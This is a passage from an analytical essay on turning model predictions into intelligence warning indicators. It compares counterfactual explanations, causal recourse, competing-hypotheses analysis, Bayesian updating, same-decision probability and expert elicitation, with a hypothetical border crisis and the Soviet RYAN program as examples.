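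Barocas and colleagues' point about direction also applies. A lending model might score people with two to four years in a job higher than people with five, so an applicant advised to stay in a job longer could stay too long and end up worse off. State A's formula doesn't have this problem, because more hostility always raises the score. But real governments may impose censorship shortly before they attack, and a more flexible model could capture that pattern. A fall in hostility would then be reassuring down to some level and alarming below it.

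### Passing a change downstream

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, express the missing information as a structural causal model. This is a set of equations, one for each variable, that give the variable's value in terms of its direct causes plus a remainder for everything outside the model. In their loan example, people save 30% of their salary:

bank balance = 0.3 × salary + remainder

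An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others in place. If an employer sets the salary at $85,000, whatever used to determine the salary no longer affects it, but the equation for savings still applies, so the savings balance changes too.

The lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores only $200,000. The counterfactual explanations are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000, each with the other number held fixed. Karimi and colleagues work out what a raise would really do in three steps:

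1. They find the remainder from the facts. It is $25,000 minus 30% of $75,000, or $2,500.
2. They set the salary to its new value, $85,000.
3. They recalculate everything downstream. The balance becomes 30% of $85,000 plus $2,500, or $28,000.

The total is now $85,000 plus five times $28,000, which is exactly $225,000. A raise of $10,000 is enough, instead of the $25,000 given in the counterfactual explanation.

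Downstream effects can also work against the change. In another example from Karimi and colleagues, a model advises farmers to move a rice paddy to higher ground. Temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 meters of elevation, and the colder air may cancel the benefit. They prove that making a counterfactual's changes in the world is generally guaranteed to produce the situation it describes only if the changed variables don't affect any others. For this reason, they suggest calling existing explanations "contrastive" instead of "counterfactual".

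For State A, suppose that nationalist newspapers respond to any withdrawal by demanding a harder line, so that press hostility rises by 0.1 for each brigade that leaves. The equation is hostility = 2.0 − 0.1 × brigades, which gives today's value of 1.2 for eight brigades. When two brigades leave, hostility rises to 1.4. The table compares this with a press that doesn't react and one that calms down at the same rate:

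| Reaction of the press when two brigades leave | Press hostility | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| None, as the counterfactual assumes | 1.2 | 49% |
| Demands a harder line | 1.4 | 53% |
| Calms down | 1.0 | 45% |

If the two brigades leave, as the counterfactual specified, but the press also demands a harder line, the model still predicts an attack. An analyst who had published the brigades' departure as the sign that would reverse the judgment would have been wrong even about the model, let alone about State A.

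This problem is easier to fix for an analyst than for a borrower. The analyst can read the newspapers after the brigades leave and enter both new values into the model. To write the indicator in advance, the analyst needs to know how press coverage has usually changed during withdrawals, and records of past standoffs may be enough to show that. A borrower deciding what to do needs to know what a raise will *cause*, which requires a causal model that almost nobody has.

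### Changing the prediction without changing the outcome

Karimi and colleagues still aim to change the model's output. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, ask whether the real outcome changes too. They call a change in the prediction "acceptance" and a change in the real outcome "improvement." In their example, a hospital uses a model to identify visitors who probably have Covid and keep them out. A visitor who takes cough drops has fewer symptoms, so the hospital admits him, but he is as infectious as before. Vaccination would have lowered both his predicted risk and his actual risk.

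To measure how often this happens, König and colleagues wrote the causal equations for four artificial or partly artificial datasets themselves. They could then calculate what would happen to each person who followed a counterfactual explanation. They did 10 runs with 200 people each:

| Dataset | Prediction changed | Outcome improved |
|---|---|---|
| Three features, all causes of the outcome | 100% | 41% |
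| Three features, one an effect of the outcome | 98% | 17% |
| Programming skill | 100% | 0% |
| Covid screening | 100% | 0% |

In the programming dataset, a model predicts whether job applicants have senior-level skill from their degree, their experience and their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The counterfactual explanations consisted only of ways to polish a GitHub profile. Even when every feature was a cause, fewer than half of the outcomes improved, because a search that stops just past a 50% threshold leaves the odds of improvement close to even.

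König and colleagues' alternative recommends changes only to causes. When they aimed for a 95% chance of improvement, using full knowledge of the equations, 95% to 98% of outcomes improved. The changes took more effort, since getting a degree is harder than posting code. The zeros in the table come from datasets in which easy changes to symptoms or profiles were available, so they may not be typical of real models. But they show that a method can change every prediction without changing any outcomes.

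Something similar could happen with State A. Suppose its government orders newspapers to tone down their coverage before a trade summit, and press hostility falls from 1.2 to 0.4. The model's probability drops to 48% and its report becomes "no attack," but the eight brigades are still at the border with the same orders. A fall in press hostility was also the nearest counterfactual on one of the two scales in the earlier example, so a search could put it at the top of the analyst's list. This could mislead the analyst whether or not State A intends to deceive anyone.

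Like Karimi and colleagues' remedy, König and colleagues' depends on knowing the causes, and they admit that causal models are rarely available. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) is part of ongoing research on what to do when the causal structure is uncertain.

### A counterfactual for interstate war

*Rational Counterfactuals* (Marwala, 2014) applies counterfactuals to war. It starts with Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait, after which George Bush went to war with Iraq, and gives the counterfactual that Bush would not have gone to war if Saddam had not invaded. Marwala calls a counterfactual "rational" if it does the most to bring about a desired result, here peace, and builds a program to find one.

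The program contains a model and a search. Marwala trained the model on 500 cases of conflict and 500 of peace between pairs of countries, drawn from Correlates of War, a standard dataset on international conflict. It is a neuro-fuzzy network, which combines if-then rules using graded categories such as "fairly close," and adjusts those rules to fit the data much as a neural network adjusts its weights. The search uses simulated annealing, a method that tries random changes and at first accepts some that make the result worse, so that it doesn't get stuck, before becoming stricter. It minimizes

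(model's output − desired output)²

This is the first term of the sum that Wachter and colleagues minimize. It omits the second term, the distance from the original case, so the search does not favor small changes over large ones.

Marwala reports one result, for a pair of countries described by seven inputs:

| Input | Possible values | "War" case | "Peace" counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between capitals | 0 (shortest) to 1 (longest) | 0 | 0.7 |
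| Shared border | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Major powers | 0, 0.5 or 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Alliance | 0 or 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Democracy | 0 to 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Economic interdependence | 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Military capability | 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The paper's labels are ambiguous because distance is "Dis" in the war case, but the peace case has no "Dis" and uses "D" for two different values. The table assumes that Marwala kept the inputs in the same order. If the two "D" values are swapped, democracy rises from 0.3 to 0.7 and distance from 0 to 0.3. Either way, the distance between the capitals increases while the countries still share a border.

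No analyst can watch for that. The change in alliance is hardly more useful. Countries either have an alliance or don't, so 0.1 and 0.8 describe no real pair, and 0.4 isn't a possible value for major powers either. So even the "war" case doesn't match any two countries as Marwala codes them. Satellites can detect an invasion of Kuwait, but none of the seven inputs records an event of that kind. Most describe lasting features of two countries, and a better search over them would still not produce a warning sign that could appear next week.

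Earlier versions of this work did not change the distance between capitals. Marwala, Lagazio and Tettey (2007), in *An Integrated Human-Computer System for Controlling Interstate Disputes*, changed only four inputs that they considered controllable: democracy, alliances, economic dependency and capability. They took 286 disputes that their neural network had correctly predicted and looked for values that would change the prediction to peace. Changing democracy alone worked in 90% of cases, alliances alone in 77%, and dependency or capability alone in all of them. *Rational Choice and Artificial Intelligence* (2017), drawing on a later book by Marwala and Lagazio, instead gives 98% for dependency and 99% for capability.

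Marwala and colleagues describe these as the shares of conflicts that "could have been avoided." They measured what König and colleagues call acceptance and reported it as improvement. The network's output changed in up to 286 cases, but nobody knows in how many of them the countries would have stayed at peace. The network also predicted 6,851 disputes that never happened, so only about one in 25 of its dispute predictions was correct.

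*Modeling and Controlling Interstate Conflict* (Marwala and Lagazio, 2007) reports the same figures and uses them to recommend that policymakers increase all four inputs to promote world peace. For capability, it suggests more military spending. But the capability input is the ratio of the stronger country's power to the weaker's, so it falls if the weaker country arms and stays the same if both arm at the same rate. Barocas and colleagues' first assumption fails here because the feature does not correspond to the recommended action.

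Democracy has a similar problem. Marwala and colleagues cite research by Mansfield and Snyder, who argue that *becoming* a democracy makes war more likely. This could be true even if established democracies rarely fight each other. A network that compares more and less democratic pairs of countries would then predict peace for a pair with a higher democracy score, even though the transition that raised the score made war more likely. Marwala and colleagues are more careful than readers might infer from their headline figures. They warn that capability changes only over decades, and that nobody should apply the model without checking its suggestions against existing ones.

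### An indicator need not be a cause

A hospital guard deciding whom to test for Covid should listen for coughs, even though cough drops don't cure it. König and colleagues accept that symptoms can be highly predictive, and that a model that relied on them less might predict less well. They object to recommending that people change their symptoms. That objection doesn't apply to an analyst, who isn't recommending anything to State A.

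State A builds a field hospital because it expects casualties. The hospital doesn't cause the attack, but it is evidence of a decision that outsiders can't observe. The strength of this evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a hospital is before an attack than otherwise. Restricting the list to causes, as König and colleagues rightly do for advice, would remove the field hospital and perhaps the empty embassy. The decision in the ruler's office is a cause and would stay on the list, but there may be no source who can report it.

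König and colleagues use a ladder of questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which helps explain why the two uses differ. The lowest rung covers questions about observation, such as how probable an attack is, given that the diplomats have returned. The second covers questions about intervention, such as how probable an attack would be if somebody made the diplomats return. The third covers questions about what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently. A loan applicant needs answers from the second or third rung. An analyst who is only watching can often stay on the first, which has the questions that a model trained on past cases is best suited to answer.

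The causal objection is therefore decisive against using counterfactuals as advice on how to act, but only part of it applies to warning. For example, the reason for a change still matters. König and colleagues prove that, in the absence of hidden common causes, the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome stays the same when people act on causes of the outcome, but can shift when they act on anything else. A fall in hostility in State A's newspapers is good evidence against an attack if it happens because the dispute is easing, but much weaker evidence if the government ordered it. An analyst could allow for this by checking whether newspapers outside the government's control have also become less hostile.

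Recommending only changes to causes isn't always enough, either. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) gives an example in which applicants get a degree because a model recommended it. The degree does make them better qualified, but applicants who needed the recommendation tend to have less autonomy, which the job also requires. Once they reapply, a degree is a weaker sign of a good candidate than it was in the training data.

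A counterfactual may also fail to describe how a situation changes over time. Suppose State A's model learned from one snapshot of each past standoff. In those data, standoffs with six brigades may have led to attacks less often than standoffs with eight. That comparison is between different crises, so it doesn't show what usually happened after a force of eight shrank to six. The democracy figures have the same weakness. An analyst would want to look at past withdrawals before turning "two brigades leave" into an indicator. If the training data contain none, the counterfactual is at best a suggestion about what to investigate.

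The objection applies again in full when a policymaker reads the list. "Diplomats return" is a reasonable indicator, because a government that still planned to attack would probably keep its diplomats at home. But a mediator who saw that their return would lower the model's estimate from 64% to 35% might press State A to reopen the embassy. If State A agreed as a favor to the mediator, the estimate would fall by the same amount, even though the plans for the attack might not have changed.

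## The view that indicators should come from competing hypotheses and evidence

The return of State A's diplomats is a good indicator only if governments rarely send their diplomats back just before they attack. An analyst can judge that from past crises, without looking at a model's weights. The analyst can find other indicators the same way, by listing what State A might be planning, working out what people would see under each plan, and watching for things that are common under one plan and rare under the others. A model may still supply the 64% estimate, but it doesn't help choose the indicators.

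### Reading across the rows

In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer describes analysts who pick the answer they suspect is right, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop once it does. Much of that evidence would support other answers equally well. Dhami et al. (2019) describe analysis of competing hypotheses as a defense against this confirmation bias, because it makes analysts consider alternatives and adjust their beliefs according to how well the evidence distinguishes one hypothesis from another.

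The analyst draws a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, then works across one row at a time, marking whether that item of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. If the marks are all the same, the item has no diagnostic value and the analyst removes it. Heuer compares such an item to a high temperature, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is sick but learns little about the illness.

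Heuer's own example, with invented evidence, is whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein is consistent with every hypothesis, since he might say one thing and do another. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are diagnostic, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning something. A matrix for State A might look like this:

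| Evidence | Attack | Exercise | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight brigades at the border | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| Diplomats withdrawn | consistent | inconsistent | consistent |
| No field hospital seen | inconsistent | consistent | consistent |

The brigades probably caused the initial alarm, but they don't help to choose among the three hypotheses. Heuer tells analysts to concentrate on inconsistent evidence, because they can find plenty of evidence that fits almost any hypothesis. The hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely. In this matrix that is the bluff, which the analyst had put at only 16%.

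Heuer calls this count a rough ranking and says that the analyst, not the matrix, must make the decision. The count leaves out how often governments in State A's position attack and how strong each inconsistency is. For example, an army that plans to attack in four weeks may not have built its hospital yet. Heuer therefore suggests that analysts can replace the marks with estimates of how probable each item of evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. These estimates also show differences that the marks hide. An observation with a probability of 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.3 under another is consistent with both, but it favors the first by three to one.

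Analysts should treat missing evidence in the same way. Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, US intelligence had reported no indication of a test in the near term. But if India was hiding its preparations, analysts should have expected to see none. Heuer advises anyone tempted to write "there is no evidence that" to ask whether evidence would be visible if the hypothesis were true. For State A, not having seen a hospital counts against an attack only to the extent that somebody has looked for one and would probably have found it.

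### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes building a similar comparison into software. Miller's earlier survey found that people ask for contrastive explanations, but the later paper argues that these don't help decision-makers enough because they justify an answer the machine has already produced. If an analyst asks why a model predicts an attack rather than a bluff, the explanation covers the evidence for an attack and against a bluff but leaves out any evidence that points the other way.

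Miller illustrates the problem with two friends who both have excellent judgment. Bluster always tells you which decision they think is right, even when they are unsure, and then gives their reasons. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you evidence for and against it and any other options you want to consider. Most decision aids work like Bluster, but when Miller surveyed the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. That is weak evidence of what they would do at work with a deadline.

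The paper's alternative, called evaluative AI, would rule out unlikely options and then provide evidence for and against any option the user wants to examine. In a prototype for diagnosing skin lesions, the software narrows seven possible conditions to three, and the doctor makes the diagnosis. For one of the three, a common skin cancer called basal cell carcinoma, the software lists the lesion's position on the back, its color, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence in favor. It lists an asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of color as evidence against.

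Miller supports the idea with Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anesthesiologists. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This suggests that analysts may safely start with the model's answer of "attack," as long as they then look for evidence against it.

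Miller's proposal is meant for decisions that are important, fairly rare and not too hurried, which describes many intelligence judgments. It will probably take more mental effort than using a recommendation, and Miller admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence as well. The paper deals mainly with evidence analysts already have. To get indicators from it, an analyst would have to add rows for things nobody has seen yet and estimate how probable they are under each hypothesis.

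### From 64% to 58%, or to 15%

Bayes' rule turns those estimates into a new probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. State A's 64% corresponds to odds of 1.75 that it will attack. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if an attack is coming, divided by its probability if none is. The rule is then a single multiplication:

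new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst might watch for two things over the next week. One is a quieter press, which has a probability of 0.4 if an attack is coming, since a government might want to lull its neighbor, and 0.5 if not. The other is a confirmed withdrawal of two brigades to their home barracks, which has a probability of 0.05 if an attack is coming and 0.5 if not. The probabilities are invented, and each has to take account of what the analyst already knows, including the eight brigades and the hostile press.

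| Observation | Probability if attack is coming | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | New probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press quietens | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 58% |
| Press does not quieten | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 68% |
| Brigades go home | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 15% |
| Brigades do not go home | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 77% |

A quieter press multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.8, from 1.75 to 1.4. That is a probability of about 58%, which ODNI still calls "likely." The withdrawal multiplies the odds by 0.1, which lowers the probability to about 15%, or "very unlikely." Both observations are evidence against an attack, but only the withdrawal would change the analyst's judgment.

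Statisticians call the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the weight of evidence, and Miller lists it among the tools that evaluative AI could use. An analyst can add the weights of independent observations instead of multiplying their likelihood ratios. The analyst can also compare the weights with the score from State A's model, because that score is the natural logarithm of the odds. A quieter press lowers the score of 0.56 by 0.22, and the withdrawal lowers it by 2.30.

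### Can the observation change the judgment?

In 2010, Adnan Darwiche and Arthur Choi introduced the same-decision probability, which is the probability that a decision would stay the same after evidence not yet seen came in. To calculate it, the analyst considers every result the new observation could have and adds up the probabilities of those that would keep the hypothesis above the decision threshold.

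With a threshold of 50%, checking the press cannot change the decision, because the probability of attack will be either 58% or 68%. The same-decision probability is therefore 1. Checking the brigades changes the decision only if they go home, which has a probability of 0.64 × 0.05 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 0.21, so the same-decision probability is about 0.79. A threshold of 55%, where ODNI's "likely" begins, gives the same two same-decision probabilities.

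A low number is therefore a reason to keep watching, and a number near 1 is a reason to stop. A high probability of attack is not a substitute for this number. *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability* (Chen, Choi and Darwiche, 2014) shows this with two versions of a system that uses four sensors to detect intruders, with a threshold of 50%. In the first version, two alarms put the probability of an intrusion at 77.5%, but there is a 22% chance that the other two sensors would reverse the decision. In the second, the probability is only 59.9%, but no readings from the remaining sensors could reverse the decision.

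The measure can also account for doubts about a source, which counterfactual searches over State A's inputs could not. In another example from Chen and colleagues, two sensors report a positive reading, and the unseen facts are whether each sensor is truthful, stuck on positive or lying. The decision stays the same in only four of the nine combinations, but those four have a total probability of 0.975, which is the same-decision probability. An analyst could treat the satellite pass through broken cloud in the same way, by adding the possibility that the count of eight brigades is wrong.

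This brings the measure close to what ODNI means by confidence. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (2021) presents it as a measure of confidence, with an example in which a decision about whether a patient smokes has a same-decision probability of 83.88%. But the resemblance is limited, because the calculation includes only the unseen evidence that somebody thought to put in the model. A model that omits every source of doubt will give a same-decision probability of 1.

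The same idea can help an analyst decide what to watch first. *On Robust Trimming of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) recommends starting with the observation that, on average, leaves the remaining ones least likely to change the decision. If State A's analyst checks the brigades first, nothing in the newspapers can reverse the judgment. If the analyst reads the newspapers first, there is still a 21% chance that the brigades will reverse it. The analyst should therefore request a satellite pass before another week of translation, at least if the two cost about the same.

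Kwisthout (2022), in *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence*, offers a yes-or-no test. The MAP ("maximum a posteriori") explanation is the hypothesis with the highest probability given the evidence. It is MAP-independent of an unseen variable if it would remain the most probable whatever value that variable turned out to have. With two hypotheses and a threshold of one half, MAP-independence is equivalent to a same-decision probability of 1.

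Kwisthout's test is meant to replace a stricter one, which treats a variable as irrelevant only if learning it would leave the probabilities exactly as they were. State A's press is relevant under the stricter test because it can move the estimate by six points, but it is irrelevant under Kwisthout's. Most things an analyst could think of would pass the stricter test for the same reason, making the list of indicators very long.

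An observation that cannot change the conclusion alone can still change it in combination with another. Suppose the foreign minister of State A has planned a trip abroad, and will leave with probability 0.4 if an attack is coming and 0.6 if not. The departure alone would lower the estimated probability of an attack to 54%. If the press also goes quiet, and the two observations are independent under each hypothesis, the estimate falls to 48%. Kwisthout calls a conclusion weakly MAP-independent of a set of variables when no single variable can change it, and strongly MAP-independent when no combination can. "Attack" is only weakly MAP-independent of this pair. Testing combinations takes a lot of computing because each additional yes/no observation doubles their number, which exceeds a million with 20 observations.

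### How much an observation is worth

Watching the press and the minister together has a same-decision probability of about 0.79, as does watching the brigades. But the pair can lower the estimate only to 48%, while the brigades can lower it to 15%. The value of information captures this difference. As Chen and colleagues present it, the analyst first chooses a reward, a score for how good it is to be in a given state of knowledge. The value of an observation is the average reward after making it minus the reward without it.

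One common reward is a reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a yes/no question, entropy is 1 at 50% and 0 at certainty. At State A's 64%, it is 0.95.

| What the analyst watches | Same-decision probability | Average fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 1 | 0.007 bits |
| Press and foreign minister | 0.79 | 0.03 bits |
| Brigades | 0.79 | 0.20 bits |

By this measure, the brigades are worth about 30 times as much as the press. If the reward is instead the chance of being right, the press adds nothing and the brigades add 15 percentage points. Chen, Choi and Darwiche, in *Value of Information Based on Decision Robustness*, define value by whether an observation leads to a decision that further information is unlikely to change.

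All of these calculations concern the main judgment, so they can miss what ODNI asks for in standard 4. For example, the list of demands made a bluff more likely than an exercise but left an attack at 64%. Bayes' rule gives that result if the probability of such a list is 0.4 before an attack, 0.16 during an exercise and 0.7 during a bluff. If no list arrives, the attack is still at 64%, but the exercise rises to 28% and the bluff falls to 8%. The same-decision probability is 1, and the value of information about an attack is zero. Yet the list is more than four times as likely during a bluff as during an exercise, which a negotiator would want to know. An analyst can see this by comparing each pair of hypotheses, as Heuer's matrix encourages.

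### Asking experts for indicators

The four probabilities for State A were made up, and a real analyst would have to get them from people. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way of doing this in *Conditional Trees* (2024). They looked for events that would change people's minds about a very uncertain question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

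They interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters," people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, for about an hour each. Each interviewee first gave a probability of extinction. The interviewer then asked for events that the interviewee considered at least 10% likely and that would substantially change this probability, usually for a series of dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event raises or lowers the probability of the next. The events did not have to be causes. Interviewees learned the method in about ten minutes, and there was a $1,000 prize for anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

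A team that included the interviewers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with definite answers. For example, "AI takes away people's rights" is too vague to check, but one of the finished questions asks whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have done any of several things, such as preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The team also adjusted thresholds that made an event almost certain or almost impossible, because people learn little from an answer they already expected. An analyst writing indicators for State A could do the same by setting a threshold between one brigade leaving and all eight leaving.

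Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how far it would move their own estimate of extinction. From these answers McCaslin and colleagues calculated each question's value of information, as a percentage of the most that any question could provide. They compared 13 of their questions with the 10 most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites:

| Question | Source | Share of maximum value |
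|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away rights or access on a large scale | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Deep learning revenue | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Superalignment success | Website | 0.28% |
| A well-known bet on the Turing test | Website | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all 10 from the websites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites (p = 0.025). Among questions that resolve later, they were 11 times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

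The comparison slightly favors the method, because people on forecasting websites choose questions that interest them, and nobody had picked the popular ones for what they would reveal about extinction. Only eight raters took part, and they spent no more than a minute on each question. The most important limitation is that the scores measure how much forecasters *expect* to change their minds. If forecasters are wrong about what an event would mean, a worthless indicator can score well. McCaslin and colleagues will have to wait until 2030 to see whether forecasters even update as those forecasters predicted they would.

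An agency could still copy the study's method. The study shows that people can name indicators without a model's help, write them precisely enough to check, and rank them by a number. There is also weak evidence that the ranking depends on whose judgment is at stake. Superforecasters, who were mostly skeptical of the danger, tended to value questions about concrete harms, while the more worried experts put more weight on whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI. An indicator list for State A might therefore need different entries for an analyst at 64% and a colleague at 20%. The method's main drawback is the labor it takes, which McCaslin and colleagues suggest reducing by shortening the interviews and using language models for some of the work.

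### The car park at the White House

Soviet intelligence spent most of the 1980s watching for a surprise nuclear attack, in a program called RYAN, after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack." The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists signs for officers to look for, including large numbers of official cars parked at the White House and officials working evenings and Sundays, canceling trips, leaving receptions early, returning early from vacation and losing their leave. It also lists a significant increase in anti-Soviet propaganda, an indicator much like the press index in State A's model.

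Most of these indicators would probably appear before a nuclear attack, but they would also appear during a budget fight, a hostage crisis or a change of government, so their likelihood ratios can't be far above 1. Some are much more diagnostic, such as the president moving to a nuclear shelter or the order to launch missiles, but those are hard to observe and might come too late.

In August 1984, the East German spy chief Markus Wolf recorded in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* that General Shapkin of the KGB had warned against being deceived by the sheer number of Western measures. Shapkin wanted a list of only those that were indispensable for a surprise attack. He also pointed out that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a real decision to attack might not set off all the indicators.

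Shapkin's rule would have helped, though it addresses only one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio. If a step is indispensable, its probability before an attack is close to 1, so its absence is reassuring, but its presence means little unless the step is also rare in peacetime. Generals must meet before a war, for example, but they also meet often in peacetime.

Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, count 292 indicators in the full catalogue. The East Germans thought they could cover 226 of them to some degree. The length of such a list can be misleading, because one innocent event may set off many entries together. NATO's exercises in autumn 1983, which included a rehearsal of nuclear release procedures called Able Archer 83, involved three kinds of activity listed in the catalogue: flying 16,000 troops to Europe, putting on protective gear and changing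 how headquarters communicated.

Treating related indicators as independent can greatly overstate the probability of an attack. Suppose ten indicators each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the initial probability of an attack is one in 1,000. An analyst who treats them as independent multiplies the odds by 1.5 ten times, which raises the probability to more than 5%. If a single exercise caused all ten, they provide about as much evidence as one, and the probability should be about 0.15%. The records don't show that the KGB did this calculation, but anyone who merely counts the indicators that have appeared makes a similar mistake.

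The reporting rules made the problem worse. According to the KGB defector Oleg Gordievsky, whom Schaefer and colleagues cite, officers abroad had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. The reports alarmed Moscow, which demanded more. A report that officers must send in peace as well as in war has a likelihood ratio near 1, whatever event it describes.

There was also a computer model. According to a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), a special KGB unit ran the model, which was supposed to measure the balance of forces objectively and warn when the Soviet Union had become dangerously weak. Historians disagree about how close any of this came to causing a war. Jones, who co-wrote *Forecasting Nuclear War*, finds the full catalogue more rational than earlier accounts had suggested, since its watchers discovered real US plans for keeping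 the government running in a nuclear war. But the KGB set aside 300 posts for the program, and its routines continued into 1989, long after relations had improved.

### What the analyst has to supply

The KGB also started from a hypothesis and worked out what people would see if it were true. It seems to have neglected the probability of seeing the same things if no attack was coming. For rare events, it is hard to estimate how likely the evidence would be either with or without an attack. Nobody had records of past nuclear first strikes, and border crises comparable to State A's are scarce too.

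Rough estimates are sometimes enough to decide whether an indicator belongs on the list. Suppose one analyst thinks that, if an attack were coming, the probability of the two brigades withdrawing first would be 0.02, and another thinks it would be 0.2. After a withdrawal, the first would put the probability of an attack at about 7% and the second at about 41%. Both would stop calling an attack "likely," so both can put the withdrawal on the list. If "likely" means above 50%, the withdrawal changes the judgment as long as its probability before an attack is below about 0.29.

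Leaving out a hypothesis can distort an estimate more than an imprecise number does, and neither Bayes' rule nor the same-decision probability can correct for the omission. The figure of 0.05 is based on the assumption that attackers seldom withdraw troops. If one attack in five begins with a fake withdrawal, and such a plan has an 80% chance of producing the movement the analyst is watching for, the figure rises to 0.2 and the estimate after a withdrawal is 41% instead of 15%. Heuer warns analysts not to drop deception from the list just because they see no sign of it, since a competent deceiver wouldn't leave any.

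The indicators may also fail to match the model whose judgment they accompany. If State A began stockpiling blood for its army, most analysts would be alarmed, but the model has no input for blood, so its estimate would stay at 64%. Conversely, a large enough fall in press hostility changes the model's output to "no attack" and is the nearest counterfactual on one scale, but on the analyst's probabilities a quieter press cannot change the conclusion. If two of the brigades go home, the model's estimate falls only to 49%, while the analyst's falls to 15%. The agency would then have to decide which estimate to publish.

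## The view that a language model can name its own indicators

A language model takes the reports themselves as input, so its answer can depend on things that the formula for State A has no input for, such as an army stockpiling blood. Anything an analyst can put into a sentence might change the answer. If a language model has drafted the judgment that State A is likely to attack, the simplest way to get indicators is to ask it what would change that judgment. A counterfactual explanation that a model writes about its own output in this way is called a self-generated counterfactual explanation.

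### The case for asking

Asking a language model for its indicators takes seconds, far less time than the Forecasting Research Institute's interviews with experts, and requires no access to the model's weights. The analyst can also ask for things the formula could not supply, such as what would make a bluff more likely than an exercise (standard 4) or what would give the estimate a firmer basis (standard 2).

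Some evidence suggests that language models are good at the first half of the job, thinking of possibilities. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took 988 cases from documents such as accident reports, company filings and scientific papers, and used a language model to remove the conclusions. Fifteen models proposed hypotheses from the remaining facts, each with evidence or a way to test it, and another language model compared the proposals in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked above a reference list that GPT-5.4 had extracted from the original documents, and the other 12 models ranked below it. Experts who judged 1,500 of the comparisons produced nearly the same ranking. But the reference list came from finished documents, not from what the original experts wrote down at the time, and the ranking did not depend on which hypotheses were true.

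Zhong and colleagues also let the models use 12 structured techniques adapted from a textbook that Heuer co-wrote, including analysis of competing hypotheses. With these techniques, Kimi K2.5's rating rose by 88 points and Claude Opus 4.6's fell by nearly 60. For comparison, about 360 points separated the best model from the worst. Ratings may fall because a model working through several techniques drops good candidates along the way. An agency therefore can't assume that telling a model to follow tradecraft will improve its list of indicators.

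The idea of holding a language model to the tradecraft standards predates this evidence. In the 2024 Belfer Center paper on AI and tradecraft, Gerald McMahon, a US intelligence analyst, worked out what a generative AI tool would need to do to meet standards 3 and 4. It would have to cite its sources, quote them exactly and separate facts from characterizations. For example, if a surveillance team reports that a driver ran through stop lights and went the wrong way on a one-way street, the tool should give those facts and cite a source if it calls the driving counter-surveillance. For standard 4, it would also have to explain why each alternative was less persuasive than the main judgment.

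McMahon quotes the directive's sentences about indicators in two footnotes but leaves them out of the requirements, partly to keep those simple enough to test. Still, one requirement comes close to testing indicators. The tool should revise its findings if a new report shows that somebody else was driving the car. The paper recommends an experiment but doesn't report one. McMahon also proposed adding a passage to Directive 203 that would require analysts to rely on their own judgment when using generative AI. ODNI has not added it, although Directive 505 partly overlaps with it.

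### Seven models and their own decision boundaries

A model's list of indicators is useful only if the listed developments would really change its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found a way to check this exactly in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They chose tasks with so few possible cases that they could ask a model about every one and map its whole decision boundary. In one task, the model reads a person's age, from 17 to 96, and one of 24 levels of education, and predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000. These inputs give 1,920 possible cases. The other two tasks, on house prices and heart disease, have four inputs each, with 1,600 and 1,936 possible cases respectively.

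They then tested the model's explanations in three steps:

1. The model makes a prediction about a case.
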